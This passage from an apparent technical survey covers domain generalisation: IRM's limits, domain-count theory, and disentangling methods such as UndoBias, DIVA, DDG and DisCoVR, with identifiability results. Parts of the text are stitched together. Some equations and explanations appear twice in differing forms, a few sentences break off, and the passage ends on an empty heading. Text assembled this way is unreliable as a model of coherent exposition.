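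For linear models, the combined method provably works whether the invariant features are partly or fully informative, but under different conditions. If they are partly informative, it still requires more than 2d domains. If they are fully informative, every value they take in a new domain must already have occurred in some source domain. Without this second condition, no algorithm can guarantee success when there is a gap between the classes in training, because many boundaries fit the data and examples from a new domain can fall between those boundaries. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, since enough data determine the line everywhere.

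The experimental results were mixed. On a simulated task with fully informative features and three source domains, the error was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and zero for the combined method. With six domains, the combined method's error was 43%, while the bottleneck without IRM's penalty had an error of 2%. The theorem applies to exact solutions, and training with two competing penalties evidently doesn't always reach them.

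### How many domains and samples are enough?

Recent theory drops some of these assumptions, mostly by setting a weaker goal. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that the domains are random draws from some distribution over domains and that one classifier in a given class does reasonably well in all of them. They aim for an error below a threshold, such as 30%, in all but a small fraction of new domains. This is stricter than a low average error, because an average of 25% could mean perfect predictions in three-quarters of the domains and only wrong ones in the rest.

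Up to logarithmic factors, a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension determines how many domains are necessary and sufficient. It is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can split in every possible way, meaning that for each subset, some classifier has an error clearly below the threshold on the domains inside the subset and above it on the others. The algorithm that achieves the bound minimises the largest error among the source domains.

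This result does not require linear or Gaussian data, or any invariant feature, but it still depends on dimension in the worst case. The new quantity is at most proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, times a logarithmic factor. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is one more than the number of inputs. The result also does not cover the reversals IRM was designed to handle. For example, if cows on beaches are common in only one domain in a thousand, that domain can be among the permitted exceptions.

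In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a required number of examples per domain that falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. This result removes none of IRM's limits. The proof assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits at least as well on average as separate classifiers for each domain, which is false when the domains need different classifiers. If two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels, separate classifiers can be perfect, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average. The bound on the error in new domains also keeps a term for their distance from the source domains, which no amount of source data reduces.

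Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, returns to the search for invariant subsets of measured variables. If the domains are diverse enough, a subset is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. An invariant subset can therefore include irrelevant variables, and only the smallest one consists of the direct causes alone. To be diverse enough, the domains must meet two requirements, and they can meet one without the other. The first is that no subset containing an effect of Y is invariant across the domains, and the second is that no subset missing a direct cause is invariant across them.

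The amount of data needed to screen the candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number, and most of the data is needed to estimate how Y depends on the selected variables in the smallest domain. This makes many inputs easier to handle, but only when the causes are among the measured variables, which rules out pixels. The method is also still sensitive to sampling. In Patel's calibration experiments, two natural designs for the invariance test rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and even the best design rejected too many.

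## How do disentangling methods separate shared from domain-specific features?

Disentangling methods keep unstable features in a separate part of the representation that the classifier usually doesn't receive, whereas IRM and the matching methods try to remove them from the representation.

Wang and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one that contains all the information about the factors that vary in the data, with each dimension (or group of dimensions) containing information about only some of them. For handwritten digits, one number might record which digit it is, a second its angle and a third the thickness of the line. Domain generalisation usually needs only a narrower kind of disentanglement, which separates the features that the domains share from those specific to each domain. Suppose the domains differ in angle and thickness, and two features record the sum and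 the difference of these quantities. Each feature mixes two factors, so the representation doesn't have one factor per dimension. It is still disentangled in the narrower sense if both features are in the domain-specific group and the identity of the digit is in the shared group.

### What each term prevents

Disentangling methods generally train on an objective that combines a prediction loss on the shared features, a penalty that keeps the shared and domain-specific features apart, and a reconstruction loss. Pictures with two independent factors, shape and colour, can illustrate why all three terms are needed. Shape determines the label, and the typical colours differ between the domains.

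| Shared features | Domain-specific features | Prediction | Overlap | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | colour | accurate | none | complete |
| shape | a constant | accurate | none | colour missing |
| shape and colour | colour | accurate | colour | complete |
| shape and colour | a constant | accurate | none | complete |

The first row is the goal. The second row would meet the training objective equally well without the reconstruction loss, and so would the third without the separation penalty, although the classifier in the third row receives the colour and may come to rely on it.

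The fourth row is a harder case because it satisfies all three terms. Its shared features contain all the information, and its domain-specific features are constant, so the two don't overlap. Practical methods therefore need an additional training objective to move colour out of the shared features. For example, they can penalise differences between the domains in the shared features, or train the domain-specific features to predict the domain.

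### Splitting the weights

An early method splits the classifier's weights instead of its features. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, treat each photo collection as a domain with its own bias. Their method, UndoBias, writes the weights of a linear classifier in domain i as

wᵢ = w₀ + Δᵢ,

where w₀ is common to all the domains and Δᵢ is an offset for one of them. Training minimises

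One disentangling method gives each domain i a weight vector wᵢ = w₀ + Δᵢ, where w₀ is shared by all domains and Δᵢ is specific to domain i. It learns both parts together by minimising ½‖w₀‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ · (errors of w₀ on all the data) + C₂ · (errors of each wᵢ on its own domain). The C₁ term trains the shared weights to work across all the domains, while the C₂ term lets each Δᵢ fit what is particular to its domain. A larger λ keeps each wᵢ closer to w₀.

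The error on an example with features x and label y, which is 1 or −1, is max(0, 1 − y w·x). This is zero when the score w·x has the same sign as y and a magnitude of at least 1. For an unseen domain, we discard the offsets and use w₀ alone. Khosla and colleagues found that w₀ did better on an unseen dataset than an ordinary classifier of the same type, at both recognising and locating objects.

Suppose the best weights on shape and colour are (2, 1) in one domain and (2, −1) in another. If we hold these weights fixed, the offsets are smallest when the shared part w₀ is their average, (2, 0), which leaves offsets of (0, 1) and (0, −1). w₀ correctly gives colour zero weight, since colour's best weight changes sign between the domains.

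Now suppose the weights on shape and colour are (2, 1) in one source domain and (2, 0.6) in the other. The average is (2, 0.8), and the offsets are (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). A spurious feature that helps in both source domains therefore stays in the shared weights. In a new domain where colour reverses, a positive example with shape 0.3 and colour −1 gets a score of 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. IRM would treat the difference between colour's two weights as evidence against colour, whereas UndoBias moves that difference into the offsets and keeps the average.

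*Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) warns that w₀ can easily overfit to biased features in this way, and recommends penalising the size of w₀ more heavily than the size of the offsets. This may help while the weights are still being trained. If the domains' weights are fixed, however, the heavier penalty only shrinks w₀, for example from (2, 0.8) to (1, 0.4), which leaves the sign of every score unchanged.

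A stricter rule would require w₀ to be orthogonal to every direction in which the domains differ. Here they differ only in colour, so the shared part would again be (2, 0). But this works only if the good feature has exactly the same weight in every domain. If the weights were (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.6), the rule would give about (0.29, −0.37), which removes most of the shape weight and reverses the sign of the colour weight.

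*Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) splits a classifier's weights into a common part and a low-rank domain-specific part, so the domain-specific offsets to the common weights can use only a few independent directions. It analyses how the rank trades off suppressing domain-specific noise against generalisation, and gives conditions under which the data determine the split.

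Li and colleagues, who introduced PACS, extended UndoBias to every layer of a neural network. Each layer has a shared set of weights plus an offset for each domain, and the network for an unseen domain uses only the shared set. With three source domains, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs would need four sets of weights, or 400,000 numbers. The method instead builds the four sets from a small core array multiplied by one matrix for the inputs, one for the outputs and one for the domains. If the core measures 50 × 20 × 2, the layer needs only 54,008 numbers. Training also sets how strongly each layer shares its weights across domains, through the domain matrix. The early layers, which detect simple patterns, shared heavily, and the last layers shared little.

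On PACS this network reached an average accuracy of 69.2%, against 67.1% for ordinary training on the pooled data. In a test that changed only the last layer, splitting its weights raised accuracy from 62.3% to 62.6%, and adding the low-rank structure raised it to 64.1%. Most of the gain in that test came from limiting the number of parameters, not from the split.

### Splitting the encoder

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, split the features directly. They designed their method for domain adaptation. One shared encoder processes pictures from both domains, and each domain also has a private encoder. A classifier receives only the shared features, while a decoder receives the sum of the shared and private features and tries to rebuild the picture. The training loss is

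L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity.

1. The task loss measures classification errors on the source pictures.
2. The reconstruction loss compares each picture with its rebuilt version. It ignores an error that is the same in every pixel, so the network need not spend capacity on getting the overall brightness right.
3. The difference loss penalises overlap between the shared and private features.
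4. The similarity loss makes the shared features alike in the two domains, through either the MMD or a domain classifier with gradient reversal. This is the further pressure that rules out the fourth row of the table above.

The difference loss is calculated separately in each domain. For each pair of one shared and one private feature, the two values for each picture are multiplied and the products are added up. The loss is the sum of the squares of these totals. If a shared feature has the values 1, −1, 1, −1 on four pictures and a private feature is an exact copy, the total is 4 and the loss is 16. If the private feature has the values 1, 1, −1, −1 instead, the total and the loss are both 0.

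But a loss of zero doesn't mean that the features are independent. If a shared feature has the values −1, 0, 1 and a private feature is its square, with the values 1, 0, 1, their products sum to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The loss is therefore zero even though the shared feature completely determines the private one. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) similarly criticises this constraint as possibly too weak to remove redundant information, and replaces it with a criterion based on information theory and a domain classifier.

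The table gives target accuracies, in per cent, for the version with a domain classifier.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial network | Domain Separation Network | The same without the difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits to digits on photo backgrounds | 56.6 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 86.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| House numbers to MNIST digits | 59.2 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
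| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 85.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

The difference loss adds one to three points of accuracy. Without it, the network still beats adversarial training by almost ten points on the transfer from house numbers to MNIST, so most of that gain comes from something else, probably reconstruction. The comparison includes no version without reconstruction, however. Bousmalis and colleagues also used some labelled target images to choose every method's settings, which domain generalisation doesn't allow.

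The separation was also visible in the decoder's output. When the decoder received only the shared features of a digit on a photo background, it produced a digit much like those in MNIST, without the background.

The design can also be used for domain generalisation because the classifier needs no private encoder for the new domain. When Li and colleagues adapted it, its average accuracy on PACS was 67.4%, only 0.3 points above ordinary training.

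### A generative model with three parts

*DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019), short for Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder, assumes that three hidden vectors produce each picture x: z_d for its domain d, z_y for its class y, and z_x for everything else. For a rotated digit, these might represent the angle, the digit and the thickness of the line.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder that maps each picture to a probability distribution q over possible hidden vectors, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from a vector drawn from q. It also has a prior, a distribution that describes where the hidden vectors should lie before we see the picture. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the prior, a measure of how much they differ. DIVA uses a separate encoder and prior for each of its three vectors, and maximises

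*DIVA: Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoders* (Ilse et al., 2020) separates shared from domain-specific features by encoding each input x into three latent variables: z_d for the domain d, z_y for the class y, and z_x for the remaining variation. The model is trained to maximise
E[log p(x | z_d, z_x, z_y)]
− β KL(q(z_d|x) ‖ p(z_d|d)) − β KL(q(z_x|x) ‖ p(z_x)) − β KL(q(z_y|x) ‖ p(z_y|y))
+ α_d E[log q(d|z_d)] + α_y E[log q(y|z_y)].
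The first term measures how well x can be reconstructed from all three variables. The KL terms, weighted by β, keep each variable's distribution close to its prior, which depends on the domain for z_d and on the class for z_y. The last two terms, weighted by α_d and α_y, encourage z_d to predict the domain and z_y to predict the class.

The first line rewards good reconstruction from all three vectors. The second keeps each vector close to its prior. The third trains one classifier to predict the domain from z_d and another to predict the class from z_y.

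Much of the separation comes from the priors. The prior for z_y has one centre per class, and the prior for z_d has one per domain. Suppose z_y also recorded the angle, so that the encoder placed upright sevens at 2 and rotated sevens at 4. If every distribution is Gaussian with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the centres. The best single centre for all sevens is 3, so each seven incurs a penalty of 0.5β. Recording the same angles in z_d adds no such penalty, because its prior can have one centre at 2 and another at 4. The decoder needs the angle to rebuild the picture, so training favours storing it in z_d.

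This penalises domain information in z_y only indirectly, so some can remain. The model also assumes that domain and class are independent, which would be false under label shift.

To classify a new picture, DIVA uses only the encoder for z_y and the class classifier. Ilse and colleagues tested DIVA on 1,000 MNIST digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, training on five angles and testing on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 97.2%, against 94.3% for a domain-adversarial network. DIVA's accuracy was about 99% for the middle angles but only 93% for 0 and 75 degrees, which lie outside the range of the training angles. Ilse and colleagues chose DIVA's settings by testing it on digits at 60 degrees, one of the six test domains.

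When training excluded images at 60 degrees as well as the test angle of 75 degrees, accuracy fell to 73.8%. Adding 60-degree images without class labels raised it to 80.6%. The model can use these images because they still have domain labels and it can learn to reconstruct them. The disentangled model therefore generalised well between the angles it had seen, but much less well beyond them.

A second test used photographs of blood cells, some infected with malaria, from ten patients, each treated as a domain. The stain that turns the parasites pink also colours the cells, by an amount that varies between patients. When the decoder used one vector at a time, z_d gave the colour of the cell, z_x its shape and z_y the location of the parasite. The probability that an infected cell got a higher score than an uninfected one averaged 95.8% for DIVA, 95.4% for the adversarial network and 95.2%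 for an ordinary network, and the differences were within the standard error. For one patient whose cells were as pink as the parasites, DIVA raised the figure from 90.6% to 93.3%, but for another such patient it did slightly worse than the ordinary network. Ilse and colleagues had chosen patients with similar infection rates, citing Zhao and colleagues' result on label shift.

### Recombining features into new pictures

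Once a model has separated the features, it can also recombine them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, use this to create training data. Their method, DDG, has a semantic encoder s for what determines the class, a variation encoder v for everything else, and a decoder D. To make a new picture, it takes the semantic features of one picture x and the variation features of another picture x′:

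x_new = D(s(x), v(x′)).

The new picture keeps the label of x. For example, a brown dog and a white horse can yield a white dog. A set of 100 pictures can form 9,900 ordered pairs of this kind. The classifier then trains on the original and new pictures, so the same semantic features appear with many backgrounds and colours.

DDG needs no domain labels, unlike most methods in either family, because the variation features include differences within a domain as well as between domains. To train the encoders, it minimises the classification loss under the constraint

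distance between x and D(s(x), v(x′)) ≤ γ.

The algorithm increases the weight of this constraint for as long as the pictures violate it.

The constraint compares the recombined picture with the original x, so it limits the changes that the method is meant to produce. Suppose swapping variation features changes the colour and moves the picture a distance of 1 from the original. If γ is 1 or more, the swap incurs no penalty. If γ is 0.5, the decoder can avoid the penalty by taking the colour from s(x) and ignoring v(x′), which puts the colour back among the semantic features. The separation therefore depends on choosing a suitable γ.

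For the versions that generate realistic pictures, Zhang and colleagues add two more losses. One uses a second network that is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. For the other, the model swaps the variation features of two pictures, encodes the resulting pictures and swaps the features back, and the loss compares the final pictures with the originals. A model that loses the shape or the colour during these steps can't reproduce the originals.

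On PACS, average accuracy was 87.2% for ERM, 88.9% for DDG without the new pictures and 89.3% with them. Most of the improvement was on sketches, where the three figures were 80.4%, 84.3% and 86.3%. On photos, DDG was slightly worse than ERM. Zhang and colleagues selected every model by its accuracy on held-out data from the test domain, so these figures are probably too high for a truly unseen domain.

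Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, also swap domain-specific features between pictures and train the classifier on the results. They add a penalty that draws the class features towards a fixed distribution, so their method combines disentanglement with a form of distribution matching.

### Changes of domain as interventions

In the example with weights (2, 1) and (2, 0.6), UndoBias treated colour as shared because it helped in both source domains. Causality-inspired methods instead look for the features that cause the label, and treat a change of domain as an intervention on the other factors. For example, drawing a giraffe in pencil instead of photographing it changes the colour and texture, but not the shape or the relation between shape and label. Colour is therefore a bad feature by this standard, even if it reliably predicted the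 label in the source domains.

Training data don't identify causes, so these methods need extra information or assumptions. Wang and colleagues describe several approaches, including imitating the intervention by changing the colours of the training pictures while keeping their labels. This requires someone to know that colour is irrelevant to the label. The same change would ruin a classifier of ripe and unripe tomatoes, which needs colour to tell them apart.

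A second approach uses pictures of the same object in several domains and requires the object's features to be independent of the domain. This is more precise than matching features within each class. If one domain has mostly young giraffes and another mostly adults, matching within the class penalises a sound feature that measures body proportions, while comparing pictures of the same giraffe doesn't. When the data doesn't record which pictures show the same object, one method first learns object features from the class labels.

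Another approach gives the training examples different weights, so that the correlations in the weighted data reflect causes. Suppose 80 of 100 cows stand on grass and 20 on sand, while 20 of 100 camels stand on grass and 80 on sand. If each cow on grass and camel on sand gets a weight of 0.625, and every other animal gets a weight of 2.5, each of the four combinations has a total weight of 50. Grass then no longer predicts the animal. The method fails if the data include no cows on sand, because there are no examples of that combination to weight.

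Some causal methods are also generative models like DIVA. They assume that the factors produce a picture by the same process in every domain. The best guess about the factors, given the picture, can still differ between domains, just as the meaning of a cough depended on how common pneumonia was. One of these methods also allows the causal and non-causal factors to be correlated, as animals and landscapes usually are, whereas DIVA treats its hidden factors as independent. The data may still not be enough to recover the true causes.

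### A recent variational method

Newer work tries to stop information from leaking between the parts. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) argue that some earlier variational methods, including DIVA, have no term that forces the part meant to be invariant to discard information that belongs elsewhere. In others, they argue, the invariant part can end up holding no information because the model reconstructs the data without it.

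Their method, DisCoVR, is for data collected under several known conditions, such as different treatments, which play the role of domains. It has an invariant vector z and a condition-specific vector w. If d is the condition, the objective is

E[log p(x|z)] + E[log p(x|z, w)] − E[log g(d|z)] − α₁ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α₂ KL(q(w|x, d) ‖ p(w|d)).

The first two terms separately reward reconstruction from z alone and from both vectors. Reconstruction from z alone keeps z from becoming uninformative. In the third term, g is a classifier that predicts the condition from z. The encoder and g have opposing training objectives, as in domain-adversarial training. The prior for w under each condition is centred on the average of z under that condition, which also helps keep z informative.

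Slavutsky and colleagues prove that this adversarial game between the encoders and the classifier has a unique solution, but only under convexity conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. Their experiments measure how well the method separates shared from domain-specific features, but not how accurately a classifier predicts in an unseen domain.

In the simplest experiment, z and w were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and only x = z + w and the sign of w were observed. Given x alone, z is Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so each method's answer can be compared with the correct one. The KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.17 for DisCoVR, 3.21 for DIVA and 1.77 for the best of the other methods.

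A second experiment used points on a rolled-up sheet, with a noisy condition label that depended on position along the roll. The information shared by z and w was 0.005 for DisCoVR and 0.336 for DIVA. One other method scored lower, at 0.002, but its reconstructions had lost the condition information. A classifier trained on them was 30 percentage points below the best possible accuracy, compared with 1.1 for DisCoVR. Low shared information is therefore a poor measure of disentanglement by itself, because a method can also achieve it by discarding information.

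They also made two copies of each MNIST digit, one without red and one without green, so that the shape remained in the blue channel of both. A vector z without colour information should produce digits in a mixture of the two colours. All the methods did about equally well when every condition label was correct. After flipping some labels, they found that only DisCoVR consistently produced the mixed colour.

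When the method was applied to photographs of faces with and without glasses, images generated from the invariant part z alone showed faint traces of glasses on every face. The invariant part cannot represent whether a face has glasses, so the method replaced that feature with an average over the two conditions.

The last data set contained 13,999 blood cells from eight patients with lupus. Some of the cells had been exposed to interferon beta, an immune signalling protein. DisCoVR's z grouped the cells by type and mixed the treated cells with the untreated ones, while w captured the effect of the treatment. In the competing methods, z either separated the cell types less clearly or still contained information about the treatment.

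## Can the factors be recovered from data, and does recovering them help?

Slavutsky and colleagues could compare learned features with the true ones in their simulations because they had generated the data themselves. Nobody knows the true factors behind a photograph or a blood cell, so confidence that a method has found them must come from a proof of identifiability. Such a proof shows that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors, up to harmless changes such as their order or units.

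### Different factors, same pictures

Suppose that two numbers determine a picture, z₁ for shape and z₂ for colour, and that they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other numbers:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. Since u and v determine z₁ and z₂, we can rewrite any program that draws pictures from shape and colour as one that draws the same pictures, equally often, from u and v. We therefore can't tell from unlabelled pictures, however many we have, which pair is the real one. But a representation that separates shape from colour mixes u with v, and vice versa.

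Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. To construct one, we can convert each factor to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate as above, and convert back.

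Non-Gaussian factors can be recovered if the data are linear mixtures of them. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, u reaches its maximum only when both equal 1, so v must then be 0. This makes u and v dependent, so a method that looks for independent factors can reject them. But the conversion by percentiles is non-linear, so this advantage disappears once we allow non-linear mixtures, as we must for photographs.

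The theorem shows that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to recover the factors from arbitrary data. A method can still succeed if its inductive biases happen to suit the data, and Locatello and colleagues ran a large experiment to see how often they do.

### An experiment with 12,600 models

Locatello et al. (2019) trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven sets of simple images, such as geometric shapes and toy cars. On each set, they trained every kind with six settings of its penalty and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They used no labels in training, but afterwards used the true factors to score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

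On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a run with a bad setting often beat a run with a good one by luck.

They also found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar quantities had no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that scored well on one data set matched or beat a random choice in 80.7% of trials on the same data with a new seed, but in only 59.3% of trials on another data set.

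Finally, they tested whether disentangled features reduce the need for labels, by dividing a predictor's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably raise this ratio. As they point out, the models had failed to disentangle reliably, so the result is weak evidence about what good disentanglement could do. An extended version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

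These models are small by current standards, and the experiment matters today mostly because it pushed researchers towards methods that use extra information. Most disentangling methods for domain generalisation already have class and domain labels, which provide some of that information.

### What domain labels and interventions add

Suppose the variance of colour is 1 in one domain and 4 in another, while the variance of shape is 1 in both. In the second domain, the covariance of u and v is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Requiring a model's factors to be independent within every domain therefore rules out u and v but allows shape and colour.

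A domain label or a time stamp can serve as an auxiliary variable. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that the factors can be recovered using such a variable. These proofs assume that the factors are independent given the auxiliary variable, and typically that every factor has some chance of changing.

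The second assumption fits domain generalisation poorly, because the shared features are the ones whose distribution does not change across domains. Suppose an object's width and height are independent standard Gaussians in every domain, while the distribution of colours varies. We can rotate the pair (width, height) by an angle that depends on the colour. For each colour, the rotated pair has the same distribution as the original, so it is independent of colour and has the same distribution in all domains. But each of its values is computed from the colour as well as the object's size. Adding domains with new colours doesn't help, because the rotated pair is still independent of colour and has the same distribution in those domains too.

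Class labels can help. If the label depends on width, the rotated pair predicts it less well than the true pair, so the prediction loss penalises the rotation. Slavutsky and colleagues' method doesn't predict a class, but it also penalises the rotation, by reconstructing the data from the invariant part alone. Their uniqueness theorem, however, doesn't show that the solution of the training problem matches the true factors.

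Interventions also provide information. An experimenter who changes only the lighting knows that only one factor has changed. This excludes u and v, because a change in colour alters both. To exclude the rotated pair, the experimenter could also vary only the widths. Width and height would then have different variances, and the distribution of the rotated pair would depend on colour. This illustrates why the proofs usually need every factor to change. Patel's invariant subsets consist of variables already measured, whereas causal representation learning has the harder task of recovering such variables from raw data such as pixels.

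Using pairs of pictures is a more direct solution. If two pictures show the same object in different colours, its width and height are the same in both, but the rotated pair of factors differs between them.

### A theorem about content and style

von Kügelgen and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They divide the factors into content c, which is the same in both pictures of a pair, and style s, which may differ. The second picture x̃ can be an augmented version of the first picture x, for instance with distorted colours. The theorem has four main assumptions:

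- A smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse produces x from c and s, so the picture determines its factors.
- The joint density of c and s is smooth and positive almost everywhere, so no range of combinations is impossible.
- The content of a pair is exactly the same. A random subset of the style factors changes, every style factor has some chance of being in that subset, and the new values can fall anywhere close to the old ones.
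- The number k of content factors is known.

The extractor g is a smooth function with k outputs between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where the entropy H measures how widely the features spread. The theorem states that for any g that achieves the minimum, g(x) is an invertible function of the content alone. The proof has three steps.

1. The squared distance is never below 0, and the entropy of features between 0 and 1 is highest when they are spread evenly. A function of the content can achieve both at once, so every minimiser must do so.
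2. Suppose that g depended on style somewhere. Because g is smooth, small changes of style would then alter the features throughout some region. Such changes have a positive probability, so the average distance would be above 0, which contradicts step 1.
3. The features therefore depend only on content. A smooth map that spreads k content factors evenly over k features must be invertible, by an earlier result, so no content is lost.

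The theorem shows that the content can be recovered as a block, though the features may still mix width with height. This does no harm if the classifier receives both. Content and style needn't be independent, and content may even cause style, as when camels mostly appear in deserts. But other combinations, such as cows on sand, must still be possible, even if rare.

In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the learned features explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. They explained only 7% of the variance in style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. A high percentage for style therefore does not prove that the features failed to separate content from style, because content alone can predict much of the style when the two are related.

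One set of tests used rendered images of seven kinds of object. When the two views differed only in how tightly they were cropped, the features learned with the strongest cropping predicted the background's hue perfectly but the kind of object no better than chance. When the views also differed in colour, the features identified the object perfectly and lost almost all information about the background's hue. The crops must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object, but training on crops alone failed to extract it.

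"Content" in this theorem means whatever stays the same within each pair. If the pairs are crops of the same beach photo, the colour of the sand counts as content. Someone therefore has to choose changes that alter the spurious features but not the useful ones. The domains in PACS don't provide such pairs, because the dataset doesn't contain, for example, a photo and a sketch of the same giraffe. Augmentation provides them only for changes that people know how to imitate.

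### Recovery, stability and accuracy are separate

A classifier may still use unstable factors even if the representation recovers every factor perfectly. Suppose a representation of Colored MNIST has one feature for the digit's shape and another for its colour. A classifier trained on these features with ERM still relies on colour, because colour predicts the label better in the training data. Some further step must reject colour, such as IRM's comparison between domains. A classifier can also use only stable features without recovering each factor separately, as with the mixture of width and height.

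Using only stable features doesn't guarantee a lower error on unseen domains either. If colour remains 90% reliable in the new domain, a classifier that uses only shape and is right 75% of the time is 15 percentage points less accurate than one that uses colour. The extractor can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring shape correctly in every photo but returning something unrelated to shape for a sketch. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, note that identifiability guarantees hold only on the training distribution, and so may not apply to such inputs.

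### Drawing unseen combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, left certain images out of training and measured how well variational autoencoders reconstructed them. In one data set, simple white shapes varied in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. There were three tests:

- **One small group missing.** They divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one. It consisted of ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom right corner.
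- **A pair of properties missing.** Training included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right.
- **A range of values missing.** Training included no shapes at all on the right.

Every model passed the first test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled its features were. When the correct output was a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and the more disentangled ones tended to draw the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. The decoder still failed, so imperfect recovery of the factors can't be the only cause.

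Another task required the model to combine factors. Given two images and the name of a property, it had to redraw the first image with that property taken from the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. A disentanglement score of 1 is perfect.

| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small group | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
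| A pair of properties | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

These failures matter most for methods such as DDG that train on recombined images, since a classifier doesn't itself need to generate images. The decoder may be least reliable for combinations missing from the training data, which are the ones most worth adding.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) discusses one suggested cause of the models' failures, which is that they never divided an image into its parts and so couldn't change one property of a single object. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) criticises tests that exclude only one corner of the range of combinations from training, because a test image can then share all but one of its relevant factors with a training image. It describes the link between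 disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as still open to debate.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) likewise calls the link unclear and focuses on factors that interact. Rotation, for example, changes the outline of a heart but not that of a circle, so a model can represent shape and rotation separately and still fail to predict how an unfamiliar combination looks.

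### Reading factors from unfamiliar images

Schott and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from images to factors, which is closer to classification. They compared 17 approaches by training more than 2,000 models on four image datasets. Four were disentangling methods, which first learned features without access to the factor values. A small network then learned to predict the factors from those features. The other approaches trained a whole network directly on the factor values.

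The hardest set contained photographs of objects on a robotic arm. In the table, a score of 100 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. PCL, which learns from pairs of related images, did best among the disentangling methods on new combinations. DenseNet and ResNet-50 are ordinary image networks, and the latter was pretrained on a large collection of other images.

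| Model | Familiar range | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (disentangling, no labels) | 79 | −6 | 11 | −10 |
| PCL (disentangling, pairs) | 96 | 11 | 22 | −4 |
| DenseNet (factor labels) | 100 | 44 | 55 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 (factor labels, pretrained) | 100 | 24 | 44 | 54 |

The disentangling methods did worse, but the other methods had an advantage because their feature extractors had been trained using the factor values. The disentangling methods' results also depended on the images. On simple scenes with the object always in the centre, all four scored above 93 on new combinations, but none scored above 38 on values beyond the training range.

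Among the disentangling models, more disentangled features went with better predictions. The correlation was 0.63, though it varied between data sets and tests. When Schott and colleagues gave the small network the true factors, it scored at least 99 in every test, so the weak point was the extractor. This doesn't contradict the failure of Montero and colleagues' decoder, because copying known factors to the output is much easier than drawing an image from them.

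When a single factor went beyond its training range, the models' predictions of that factor moved towards its training average, but their predictions of the other factors remained nearly as accurate, though more variable. This is encouraging for domain generalisation because, for example, an error about an unfamiliar colour may have little effect on predicting a label that depends on shape.

### When the extractor has data from the new domain

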